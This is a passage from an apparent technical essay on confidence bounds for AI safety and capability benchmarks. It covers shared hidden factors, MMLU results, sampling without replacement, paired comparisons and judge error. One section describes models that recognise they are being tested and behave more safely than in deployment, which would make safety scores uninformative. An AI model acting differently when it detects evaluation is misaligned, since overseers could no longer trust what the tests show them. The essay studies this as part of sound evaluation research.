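$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(f-\mathbb{E}f)}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{sU}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sW}\mid\Theta\big]\Big]\le\exp\!\Big(\frac{s^2}{2}\Big[\tfrac14\sum_i c_i^2+\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2\Big]\Big).$$

Write $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2$, the effective variance proxy, for the sum in the last square brackets. By Markov's inequality, as in McDiarmid's proof, an error of $t$ or more in either direction has probability at most $2e^{-t^2/(2\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2)}$. Solving for the half-width gives

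$$t=\sigma_{\text{eff}}\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{mix}}=0$ this is McDiarmid's inequality. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma always permits $\sigma_{\text{mix}}=1/2$, which gives the half-width of 136 points again. The theorem is therefore useful only if the evaluator can justify a smaller value.

Lin and colleagues show by example that the shared-factor term can't always be left out. They set the hidden rate at one half plus a quarter of the average of $n$ coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The two terms of $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2$ are then $1/(4n)$ and $1/(16n)$. For large $n$, the score is approximately normal, and its variance is the sum of these two terms.

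### The 520 prompts again

The hidden rate of 15% or 25% has $\sigma_{\text{mix}}=0.05$. For the plain share of harmful answers to 520 prompts,

$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=\frac{1}{2080}+0.0025\approx0.00298,\qquad t=\sqrt{2\ln(40)\,\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2}\approx0.148.$$

The corrected half-width is 14.8 points, compared with 6.0 for independent items. Quadrupling the benchmark to 2,080 prompts would halve the independent half-width but reduce the corrected one only to 13.9. Adding more items can't bring the corrected half-width below $\sqrt{2\ln(40)\times0.0025}$, or about 13.6 points.

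The design effect leads to the same conclusion. If we treat the benchmark as one family with a correlation of 0.016, the design effect is 9.1 and the 520 prompts are as informative as 57 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of prompts would be only as informative as 64 independent ones. The normal approximation gives a half-width of 10.4 points here, so about 4 of the 14.8 points arise because the bound is conservative.

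Smaller shared factors widen the bound much less. The shared-factor term exceeds the sampling term when $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ is larger than $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 2.2 points for 520 items. When $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ is one point, the half-width is 6.5 points.

### The MMLU study

Lin and colleagues applied their method to MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a capability benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They tested six small open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The score was the average of the 57 subject accuracies.

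Their model gives each subject a hidden accuracy and assumes the questions are independent given that accuracy. It groups the subjects into four domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other). Within a domain, the hidden accuracies are draws from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution from 0 to 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They estimated the parameters from the number of correct answers in each subject.

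A beta variable has a variance proxy of at most $1/(4(\alpha+\beta+1))$, so a large $\alpha+\beta$ means that the subjects in a domain are much alike. Write $s_d^2$ for this proxy in domain $d$, $K_d$ for its number of subjects, $K$ for all 57 and $m_k$ for the number of questions in subject $k$. Then

$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=\frac{1}{4K^2}\sum_k\frac{1}{m_k}+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_d K_d\,s_d^2.$$

The table shows the resulting half-widths in percentage points at 95% confidence. The fourth column, which is not in the study, is 1.96 times the published standard deviation of the subject accuracies, divided by $\sqrt{57}$.

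| Model | Score | Independent questions, normal approximation | Independent subjects, normal approximation | Bound of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 3.9 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 4.4 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 3.0 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 3.2 | 4.70 |

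The bound is four to seven times as wide as the error bar for independent questions, partly because the error bar is a normal approximation and the bound is conservative. Even for 14,042 independent questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.15 points, and slightly more when the score is an average over subjects of unequal size.

The intervals in the fourth column use the normal approximation throughout and are still three to five times as wide as those in the third, so most of the widening reflects real and large differences between subjects. For example, Gemma 2 9B answered 39% of the questions correctly in its worst subject and 95% in its best.

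The fourth column is also essentially the family correction, with subjects as families. Its closeness to the bound shows that the study measured the effect of families. Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed because four are too few to estimate how domains vary. Their reported half-widths include no term for a factor above the subjects, though they note that a general ability behind all the domains would require such a term. Every part of the reported half-widths would shrink if MMLU had more subjects, so the study is better evidence for correcting for families than for correcting for a factor that affects every item.

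Lin and colleagues also checked whether the differences between subjects were stable. They split each subject's questions into random halves 500 times and correlated the subject accuracies from the two halves within each domain. The mean correlations ranged from 0.66, for the smallest model in STEM, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities, so the differences are clearly more than noise. But any fixed list of easy and hard subjects would pass this check, even if nobody had sampled the subjects from a wider population. They present the check as a diagnostic, not as a test of infinite exchangeability.

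### Bounding the hidden mean by its extremes

Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, make no assumption about the tails of the hidden factor. They use the lowest and highest values, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$, that the hidden mean can take. For an average $\bar X_n$ of infinitely exchangeable results between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\bar X_n\notin[\mu_--t,\;\mu_++t]\big)\le2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

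The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality at each fixed value of the factor. With high probability, the score is close to its mean given that value, and this mean lies between the smallest and largest conditional means. Averaging over the factor preserves the inequality.

When the hidden mean has a limited range, this can be the better bound. If the hidden mean is either 15% or 25%, the score lies within 11.0 points of 20% with probability at least 95%, while the sub-Gaussian bound gives 14.8 points. Gottschling and Caprio consider a hidden mean spread evenly between 30% and 70%. With 520 items, their bound places the score within 26 points of 50%, and the sub-Gaussian bound places it within 32.

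Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which the hidden rate is either 0% or 100% with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and 50% otherwise. Because the extremes are 0% and 100%, the bound of Gottschling and Caprio does not limit how far the score can be from 50%, but the proxy $\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2$ tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

However, the proxy shrinks very slowly as the extreme cases become rarer, because the sub-Gaussian condition has to hold for every $s$, and at large $s$ the rare cases dominate the average. For small $\varepsilon$, the smallest valid proxy is about $1/(8\ln(2/\varepsilon))$. If the extreme cases have a probability of one in a thousand, the half-width for 520 items is still 35 points, and at one in a million it is 26.

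Setting the rare cases aside works much better. The hidden rate is exactly 50% with probability 99.9%, so we can reserve 0.1 percentage points of the permitted 5% error probability for the exceptions and apply Hoeffding's inequality with the remaining 4.9. This gives a half-width of 6.0 points. More generally, an evaluator who can specify a range that almost always contains the hidden mean can use its ends as $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ and add the probability that the mean falls outside it to the error probability.

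Gottschling and Caprio also prove a result that needs no knowledge of the hidden factor. Let $L$ be the value that the score would approach if the benchmark continued forever under the same value of the factor. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\bar X_n-L|\ge t\big)\le2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The average of the 520 results therefore lies within 6.0 points of $L$ with 95% probability, no matter how much the hidden factor varies. If the target is the harm rate under this particular judge, the bound needs no correction, even if the judge is strict. The shared-factor term matters when the target is an average over judges, or over whatever else the hidden factor represents.

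### A model that recognises the test

In safety testing, the hidden factor may be the model's inference that it is being tested. If the model then follows one policy on every item, that single inference shifts the whole score.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how large such a shift can be. Four open-weight models answered the same 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Each prompt appeared once after a neutral opening and once after a note saying that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation. The note raised the refusal rate in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 13.8 percentage points overall and 10.6 in English. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters and ran without a reasoning mode, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Garg and colleagues also cite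 a contrary result by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when models say they recognise an evaluation, that recognition has a limited effect on their behaviour.

Suppose that in each run a model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, decided once for all items, and that each extra refusal means one fewer harmful answer. The English gap of 10.6 points then gives $\sigma_{\text{mix}}=0.053$ and a half-width of 15.6 points for 520 items. Recognition can also shift a score in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

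One inference may not cover all the items, because benchmarks usually put each prompt in a separate conversation, and the model can reach a different conclusion each time. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they elicited the most remarks about being tested. Even so, 65% of the runs contained no such remark, and their frequency varied between prompts.

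The model's refusal rate also varied with the kind of test it suspected. It refused in 35% of the runs where it did not mention being tested, 43% of those where it wrote only that the user was testing its capabilities, and 80% of those where it wrote only that the user was testing its limits on safety. These are correlations, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

McDiarmid's inequality already covers recognition to the extent that it varies independently from one answer to the next. Only changes in the overall frequency of recognition belong to the shared factor. Suppose the model recognises the test in 25% of its answers under one version of the benchmark and 45% under another, and both versions are equally likely. If the harm rate differs by 10.6 points between recognised and unrecognised items, the hidden harm rate differs by 2.1 points between the versions, and the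 half-width rises only from 6.0 to 6.6 points.

Kaur considers the opposite extreme, where one policy governs every answer and the results depend on the model's safety only through that policy. The answers together then carry no more information about safety than the policy does. With two possible policies, they carry at most one bit, whether the benchmark has 520 prompts or 520,000. If safe and unsafe models both refuse everything once they recognise a test, the answers carry no information about safety.

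Widening the interval only partly solves this problem. If a model recognises every official test, the factor doesn't vary between tests, so $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ is zero and the half-width of 6.0 points is correct for the harm rate under testing. The harm rate in deployment may still be 10 points higher. The shared-factor term covers that difference only if the evaluator treats testing and deployment as two draws from one distribution, and repeating the recognised test can't show whether that is reasonable. Running the same prompts with and without signs of a test, as Garg and colleagues did, measures part of the difference directly.

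### A factor observed once

The hardest part in practice is choosing $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$. We would expect a score of 20% from a harm rate fixed at 20%, but also from a widely varying hidden rate that happened to land near 20% this time. Adding test items gives a more precise estimate of the present rate but no information about how much it could vary between draws, because all the items share one draw of the factor.

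Neither bound avoids this difficulty. Gottschling and Caprio acknowledge that theirs alone does not give a usable confidence interval, since the extreme means are generally unknown. Lin and colleagues could estimate their subject term because MMLU has 57 subjects, but their half-widths leave out the uncertainty in the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They say that estimating $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ without such a model is an open problem.

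An evaluator can create more draws of some factors, such as by having several judges rule on the same answers. The sample size for estimating how much the judges' effects vary is then the number of judges. With five judges and normally distributed effects, the estimated standard deviation will typically be off by about a third, and even the true standard deviation is only a lower limit for $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$. For a factor such as the way one team thinks about harm, a second draw may require another team and another benchmark.

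### Subjects nobody sampled

The theorem also assumes that the observed items could be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. MMLU uses 57 hand-picked subjects, and it's unclear what distribution a 58th would come from. The same doubt applies to a safety benchmark whose hazard categories come from a company's usage policy.

Lin and colleagues accept that infinite exchangeability is a modelling assumption that can't be proved from one finite benchmark. They think whether it is needed depends on the quantity being estimated. The shared-factor term is unnecessary if the target is only the score on the existing list of items, and it cancels when a random subset is used to estimate the full-list score. But a claim about a model's broader ability requires an assumption about subjects that nobody has tested. This is a fair reason to include the term, although it doesn't help to estimate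 the term's size.

Shuffling a list makes it exchangeable, but only in the finite sense. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables* that a finite exchangeable list need not have the two-step structure of de Finetti's theorem and can have negative correlations. Infinite exchangeability rules out negative correlations. Lin and colleagues consider this restriction natural for MMLU, because a model that does well in abstract algebra will probably do well in formal logic too.

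A shared hidden factor is a less natural assumption when a builder kept a list of 520 prompts because a reference model fails on exactly half of them. Once the list is in random order, the correlation between two of that model's results is $-1/519$, and a shared hidden factor can't produce a negative correlation. The model's score on the list is always exactly 50%, so a positive $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$ would add uncertainty that isn't there.

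## Treating the item list as fixed

The corrections for families and hidden factors both assume that a random process picked the prompts from a wider population. No such process produced the 520 hand-written prompts, so no record can show whether they were independent or exchangeable, and nobody can draw a second list in the same way to check. The model's answers do vary by chance, because software uses random numbers to choose each word. A random number generator also picks the prompts if the evaluator tests only a random part of the list.

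The best argument for treating the list as fixed is that the evaluator controls both of these kinds of chance. Independence then depends on the test procedure, which the evaluator can arrange and an outsider can check, rather than on an assumption about how people wrote the prompts. The drawback is a narrower target quantity, the model's expected score on this particular list. Sometimes that is what people want to know. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions, and a company may likewise keep a list of requests that its model must never fulfil.

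### Independent answers to related prompts

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge rules the model's answer to prompt $i$ harmful, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities over the list. Once the list is fixed, each $p_i$ is a constant. Ten paraphrases may have nearly the same $p_i$, and a list filtered for difficulty may have high values throughout, but neither makes the rulings on different prompts dependent.

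Suppose the model answers each prompt in a fresh conversation with its own random numbers, and the judge rules on each answer separately. A harmful answer to the first prompt then doesn't change the distribution of the later results, which is what McDiarmid's proof needs. The results needn't have equal probabilities, so for a plain average

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f-\bar p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

for any list, however its builders wrote, filtered or attacked their way to it. The half-width for 520 prompts is 6.0 points, with no correction for templates or authors.

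The real error is usually smaller. If $v$ is the variance of the $p_i$ across the list, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-v}{n}.$$

The normal approximation gives a half-width of 3.9 points for a model that has a 30% chance of answering each prompt harmfully, and zero for one that always answers the same 30% of prompts harmfully. We can't distinguish these models from a single run, so the usual error bar of 3.9 points is an upper limit.

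Repeated answers make it possible to estimate the variance. Wang shows that averaging the variance within each question gives a far more precise estimate than running the whole benchmark several times and comparing the scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate based on whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

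### What breaks the independence

Independence fails most obviously when state carries over from one item to the next. If the evaluator asks all the prompts in one conversation, or an agent keeps its notes between tasks, an early refusal can make later refusals more likely. Clearing the state after each item solves this. When the carried state is part of the test, the independent unit is the whole session. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial when each probe depends on the last answer. A second trial requires a new session with a different operator or seed and no shared state.

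Shared random seeds are easier to overlook. Wang notes that the variance calculation requires the random choices to act independently on each question, as if every question had its own seed. In an extreme case, the software draws a single random number and compares it with every $p_i$. If every $p_i$ is 30%, either all 520 answers are harmful or none is. Real models draw many numbers per answer, so the effect should be weaker, but giving each prompt its own seed takes no extra effort. Training seeds are different because one trained model answers every prompt, so a claim about the average over training runs needs several trained models.

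A judge that sees several answers together can violate both of McDiarmid's conditions, because it may grade each answer relative to the others. The rulings then depend on one another, and replacing one answer changes many of them. If the judge reads 20 answers at a time, the evaluator can still treat each batch as one independent unit. For 520 prompts, that leaves 26 units and a half-width of 26.6 points, compared with 6.0 when the judge reads each answer alone.

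The model must also produce the scored answers after the list is final. If a builder keeps only the prompts the model just failed and reports those same failures, the score is 100% by construction. Fresh answers to the same prompts are independent again, and the bound holds for the model's expected score on the filtered list.

Some conditions affect a whole run. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and warned against treating differences of that size as changes in the model. With the server fixed, the results can still be independent, but their average estimates the harm rate on that server.

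### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Kaur gives a published example in which the choice of trial matters. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses, but the reported count is of prompts.

If the prompts are a sample from a population, a trial is a prompt with its five responses. Four of the 328 trials are flagged, and Kaur's exact 95% interval for the rate of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The interval assumes the prompts are independent draws, so it would need the family correction if many came from the same template.

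If the list is fixed, each response is a trial, and the target can be the harm rate per response on these 328 prompts. Kaur considers this rate more relevant to a deployment claim, because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report the number of harmful responses. If a prompt was flagged whenever at least one response was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. Exact intervals for those two counts, which also allow for chance in the responses, together extend from about 0.07% to 1.9%.

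In one of the four cases, the attack worked in about half of the sampled responses. Kaur describes this in words as intra-cluster correlation, which is correct on the population view because one harmful response suggests that the prompt is vulnerable and so makes another more likely. On the fixed-list view, the prompt has a $p_i$ of about one half, and its five responses are independent. The model's behavior is the same on both views, but only the population view treats the prompt's vulnerability as random.

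### Testing a random part of the list

An evaluator who can't run the full list can draw part of it at random. Suppose each of the $N$ items would give a result between 0 and 1, and let $\mu$ be the average of all $N$ results. The evaluator draws $n$ different items and calculates their average $\bar X_n$. The draws are dependent because no item can come up twice, but this dependence tends to bring $\bar X_n$ closer to $\mu$ than independent draws would. Each harmful result drawn leaves fewer among the remaining items, so later draws tend to partly offset errors from earlier ones.

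Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, used a martingale to turn this into a tighter bound. After $k$ draws, let $R_k$ be the average result of the items not yet drawn. The next draw takes one of them at random, so the expected change in $R_k$ is zero. The change itself is

$$R_k-R_{k-1}=\frac{R_{k-1}-X_k}{N-k},$$

which lies in an interval of length $1/(N-k)$. Unlike in the general dependent case, we know exactly how far each result moves the forecast for the unseen items. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies to every step, and the two-sided result is

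$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\bar X_n-\mu|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/N}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks as the subset covers more of the list, but it is still $1/N$ at $n=N$, where the error must be zero. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, replace it with $(1-n/N)(1+1/n)$, which reaches zero at $n=N$ and is smaller than the original denominator when the subset exceeds half the list. They also prove bounds that use the variance of the results, which are typically tighter when that variance is small, as it is for rare harms.

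Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, allows unequal weights. The weights $w_i$ belong to positions in the random order, so whichever item comes first receives $w_1$. For results between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\Big|\sum_i w_i(X_i-\mu)\Big|\ge t\Big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{(1+\epsilon_N)\sum_i w_i^2}\right),\qquad \epsilon_N=\frac{H_N-1}{N-H_N},$$

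where $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$. If no weight is negative, $\epsilon_N$ can be left out. Barber shows with a list of two opposite results why negative weights need it. The difference between the two is always as large as possible, whereas two independent draws would agree half the time. For 520 items the correction widens the interval by only about 0.6%.

### Which theorem covers a fixed list?

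Lin and colleagues derive a bound for the same problem from their theory of hidden factors. In the difference between the subset average and the full-list average, each drawn item has weight $1/n-1/N$ and each of the others has weight $-1/N$. These weights add up to zero, so a hidden factor that raises the expected result of every item equally has no effect on the difference. The shared-factor term disappears, leaving

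$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\bar X_n-\mu|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2nN}{N-n}\right).$$

However, the theorem assumes that the list is the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. A shuffled fixed list is exchangeable but can't be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence, so the theorem can fail. For example, if a list has one harmful item and one harmless item and we test one at random, the score is 0 or 1 while the full-list average is 0.5, so the error is always 0.5. By the theorem's formula, the probability of an error that large would be at most $2e^{-1}$, or about 74%.

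The bounds of Serfling, Bardenet and Maillard, and Barber do cover fixed lists. For large lists the difference is negligible. Lin and colleagues tested their bound on six models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions, calculating how much accuracy on a random subset would differ from accuracy on the full set. The table gives the results in percentage points. The observed columns show the error that 95% of subsets do not exceed, averaged over the six models and for the model with the largest error.

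| Questions drawn | Share of MMLU | Guaranteed half-width | Observed, average | Observed, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.8% | 8.51 | 5.85 | 6.17 |
| 500 | 3.6% | 5.96 | 4.10 | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 4.14 | 2.86 | 2.99 |
| 2,000 | 14.2% | 2.81 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| 5,000 | 35.6% | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 71.2% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The observed errors come from fixed sets of recorded answers, the setting that the theorem of Lin and colleagues doesn't cover. But Serfling's bound gives the same guaranteed half-widths to two decimal places, so the guarantees in the table are sound. They are also conservative, since errors exceeded the guaranteed half-width in at most 0.7% of subsets for any model, while the bound permits 5%. Most of the gap arises because the guarantee doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

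The subset has to be random. If the file lists one subject after another, the first 5,000 questions leave out entire subjects, whereas under infinite exchangeability they would be as good as any other 5,000. The evaluator must also choose the subset without looking at the results.

The guarantee applies to the score the evaluator would have recorded on the full list. For a random 260 of 520 prompts, the half-width around that score is 6.0 points. If the target is instead the model's expected score on the list, the model's answers also vary by chance, and the half-width is 8.4 points, the same as for 260 independent draws.

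Severity weights require a different design because they belong to particular prompts, not to positions in a random order. Suppose 20 severe prompts carry half the weight of a 520-prompt benchmark. If the evaluator draws 260 prompts at random and scales up their weighted results, the half-width is 78 points, because the score depends heavily on how many of the 20 are drawn. Running all 20 severe prompts and a random 240 of the other 500 uses the same number of prompts and reduces the half-width to 3.2 points.

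### Replacing faulty items

The bounded-difference constants are useful even when nothing is random. Suppose an audit finds that 20 of 520 items have a wrong scoring rule or an incoherent prompt. Correcting them changes at most 20 results, and each result moves a plain average by at most $1/520$, so the score changes by at most $20/520$, or about 3.8 percentage points. This limit holds regardless of how the items depend on each other or how the auditor found the faults. It also holds if the 20 items are deleted instead of corrected.

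Knowing the current results on the faulty items narrows the range. If 6 of the 20 are currently counted as harmful, correcting all 20 can lower the score by at most 1.2 points and raise it by at most 2.7. For other scores, the change is at most the sum of the faulty items' constants. A worst-category score can therefore move by up to 38 points if all 20 faults are in one category of 52 items.

### Comparing two models on the same list

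Evaluators often want to know whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one. If both versions answer the same fixed list of prompts, the evaluator can test whether behaviour on those prompts has changed without assuming a wider population. A model's expected score on the list may matter little by itself, because nobody deploys a model on that list.

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the two models' results on prompt $i$. The gap between the scores is the average of the paired differences $B_i-A_i$. On a fixed list of 520 prompts, the two models produce 1,040 independent answers, each of which can move the gap by at most $1/520$, so the half-width is 8.4 points. If the prompts are instead independent draws from a population, the independent unit is a prompt with both its answers. Each unit can move the gap by at most $2/520$, which gives a half-width of 11.9 points.

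These are worst-case figures. Applying Wang's split of the variance to the paired difference can show how much treating the item list as fixed matters in practice. Item noise then comes from variation in the gap between the models from prompt to prompt, and answer noise comes from variation in each model's answers to the same prompt. Treating the list as fixed removes item noise, and averaging several answers to each prompt reduces answer noise. Pairing also reduces item noise, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference.

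Suppose the old version answers half the prompts harmfully 40% of the time and the rest never, while the new version does so 50% of the time on the same half. Their harm rates are 20% and 25%. For 520 prompts, the normal approximation gives these half-widths for the 5-point gap:

| Answers per prompt | Same prompts, list fixed | Same prompts, drawn from a population | Separate prompts for each version |
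|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

The first two columns barely differ because the same prompts are hard for each version. Treating the list as fixed or as a sample then makes little difference, as long as the prompts would be independent draws if sampled.

In Wang's measurements of many pairs of language models on capability tests, answer noise in the paired difference was typically larger than item noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the standard error from items was about a sixth of the standard error from answers. Without pairing or averaging, two models with accuracies near 50% on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using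 both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The pattern depends on how the model samples its answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise exceeded answer noise at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices less random. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the balance between the two kinds of noise has not yet been measured for harmful answers. A safety update that blocks one type of attack but makes the model vulnerable to another could produce large item noise even if the overall score stays the same.

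Kaplan used paired comparison on a safety test and first checked whether it found a difference when nothing had changed. Each of 40 model configurations answered the questions about self-interest twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Pairing also removes some judging errors. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change to the model, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spot. This is right for a constant offset, but a judge that misses a third of all harmful answers also shrinks the gap by a third, while preserving its direction. A true rise from 20% to 30% would appear as a rise from 13.3% to 20%.

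Even on a fixed list, benchmark results can depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one trained on mostly harmful advice gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 percentage points less often, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points.

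Wang rejects the fixed-list view for most benchmarks because people usually care about an underlying ability, not particular questions. Suppose two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on this list, since there is no answer noise. But if each model is right on a random selection of the questions, another 100 questions could easily reverse a gap of two. The same applies if the old version of a model gives 50 harmful answers and the new version gives 52. The new version certainly did worse on these prompts, but calling it less safe in general requires an argument about prompts that aren't on the list.

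## The objection that selected items centre the bound on the wrong rate

To call a model less safe in general, an evaluator has to specify which other prompts matter and show that the listed ones represent them. This is difficult because benchmark builders choose prompts for being hard, varied or likely to succeed. On one view, this selection mainly changes the rate being estimated, not the width of the interval. Correcting for prompt families or a shared factor widens the interval around the expected score. But if the expected score is 43% and the rate that matters is 30%, the interval has the wrong centre, and adding prompts only makes it narrower.

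### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues state this view most fully. Their ideal criterion of harm $s$ and distribution of harmful requests $\mathcal D$ belong to a threat model, which also specifies the conditions under which an attacker works. For a model $L$ that gives one answer to each prompt $x$, the target is the attack success probability

$$\alpha=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[s(L(x),x)=1\big].$$

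The attack success rate estimates $\alpha$, but McDiarmid's inequality does not bound the difference between $\alpha$ and the rate's expected value.

Chouldechova and colleagues looked for such a distance in 160 prompts from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 kinds of prohibited use. Even with no attack, judges had counted 31% to 52% of the prompts as successes, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many prompts asked for nothing prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues published verdicts on the ten prompts about political activities, comparing each with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something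 prohibited.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten independent prompts give a half-width of 42.9 points, so these rates were imprecise anyway. A thousand prompts like these would reduce it to 4.3 points, but the result would still measure how often models answer mostly borderline or permitted questions. The audit gives individual verdicts for only ten of the 160 prompts, so it doesn't show how far off the overall rate is.

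Comparisons between hazard categories have a similar weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the prompts in one category may be like a beginner's test and those in another like a graduate exam. A model's higher failure rate on the first category may reflect how the builder wrote the prompts. The comparison would make sense if each category's prompts were draws from the harmful requests that real users send.

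Evaluators can also change which rate they estimate by selecting among answers. In one published comparison, a method with a success rate of 89% appeared far better than one with 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers per prompt and judged the one that a scoring model ranked highest, while for the second they judged a single answer. The two rates estimate different quantities because the first method had 392 chances per prompt to elicit harm and the second had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 unmodified prompts and counted any success, they obtained 83% for a model for which Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one answer. The two studies also used different judges and sampling settings, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

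### Judge errors as bias

A judge makes two kinds of error. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful answers that it flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If these rates are the same for all prompts, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers at a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. Their expected scores still differ, at 46% and 60%, if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second. With 520 prompts for each model, the bound places each score near its own expected value, and an evaluator would probably report a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

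Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. At least one of these judges ranked the two models wrongly, and an interval for chance variation would not show which.

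An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them by solving the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For both models in the example, this gives 50%. The correction also divides the half-width by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, here 0.6, which widens it from 6.0 points to 9.9. To learn the error rates, the evaluator needs people to check a sample of answers from each model, and the uncertainty from that sample widens the interval further. For rare harms, the correction has to be very precise. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, then about 85% of the flagged answers are harmless.

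### Test prompts and deployment prompts

Kaur states the objection without relying on any particular benchmark. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts, $P$ the distribution in deployment, and $h(x)$ the probability that prompt $x$ elicits harm. A test with no harmful answers limits the average of $h$ under $Q$ but not under $P$, because the harm may be confined to a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test and very common in deployment.

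Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 0.1% of $Q$ and 10% of $P$, and never fails otherwise. A test of 520 prompts drawn independently from $Q$ has a 59% chance of containing none of that kind, so the score will probably be zero. The bound then correctly places the failure rate under $Q$, which is 0.1%, below 6.0%, but the failure rate in deployment is 10%.

To carry a result from $Q$ to $P$, the evaluator needs an assumption that links them. One possibility is that no kind of prompt is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in the test, in which case

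$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]\le w\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

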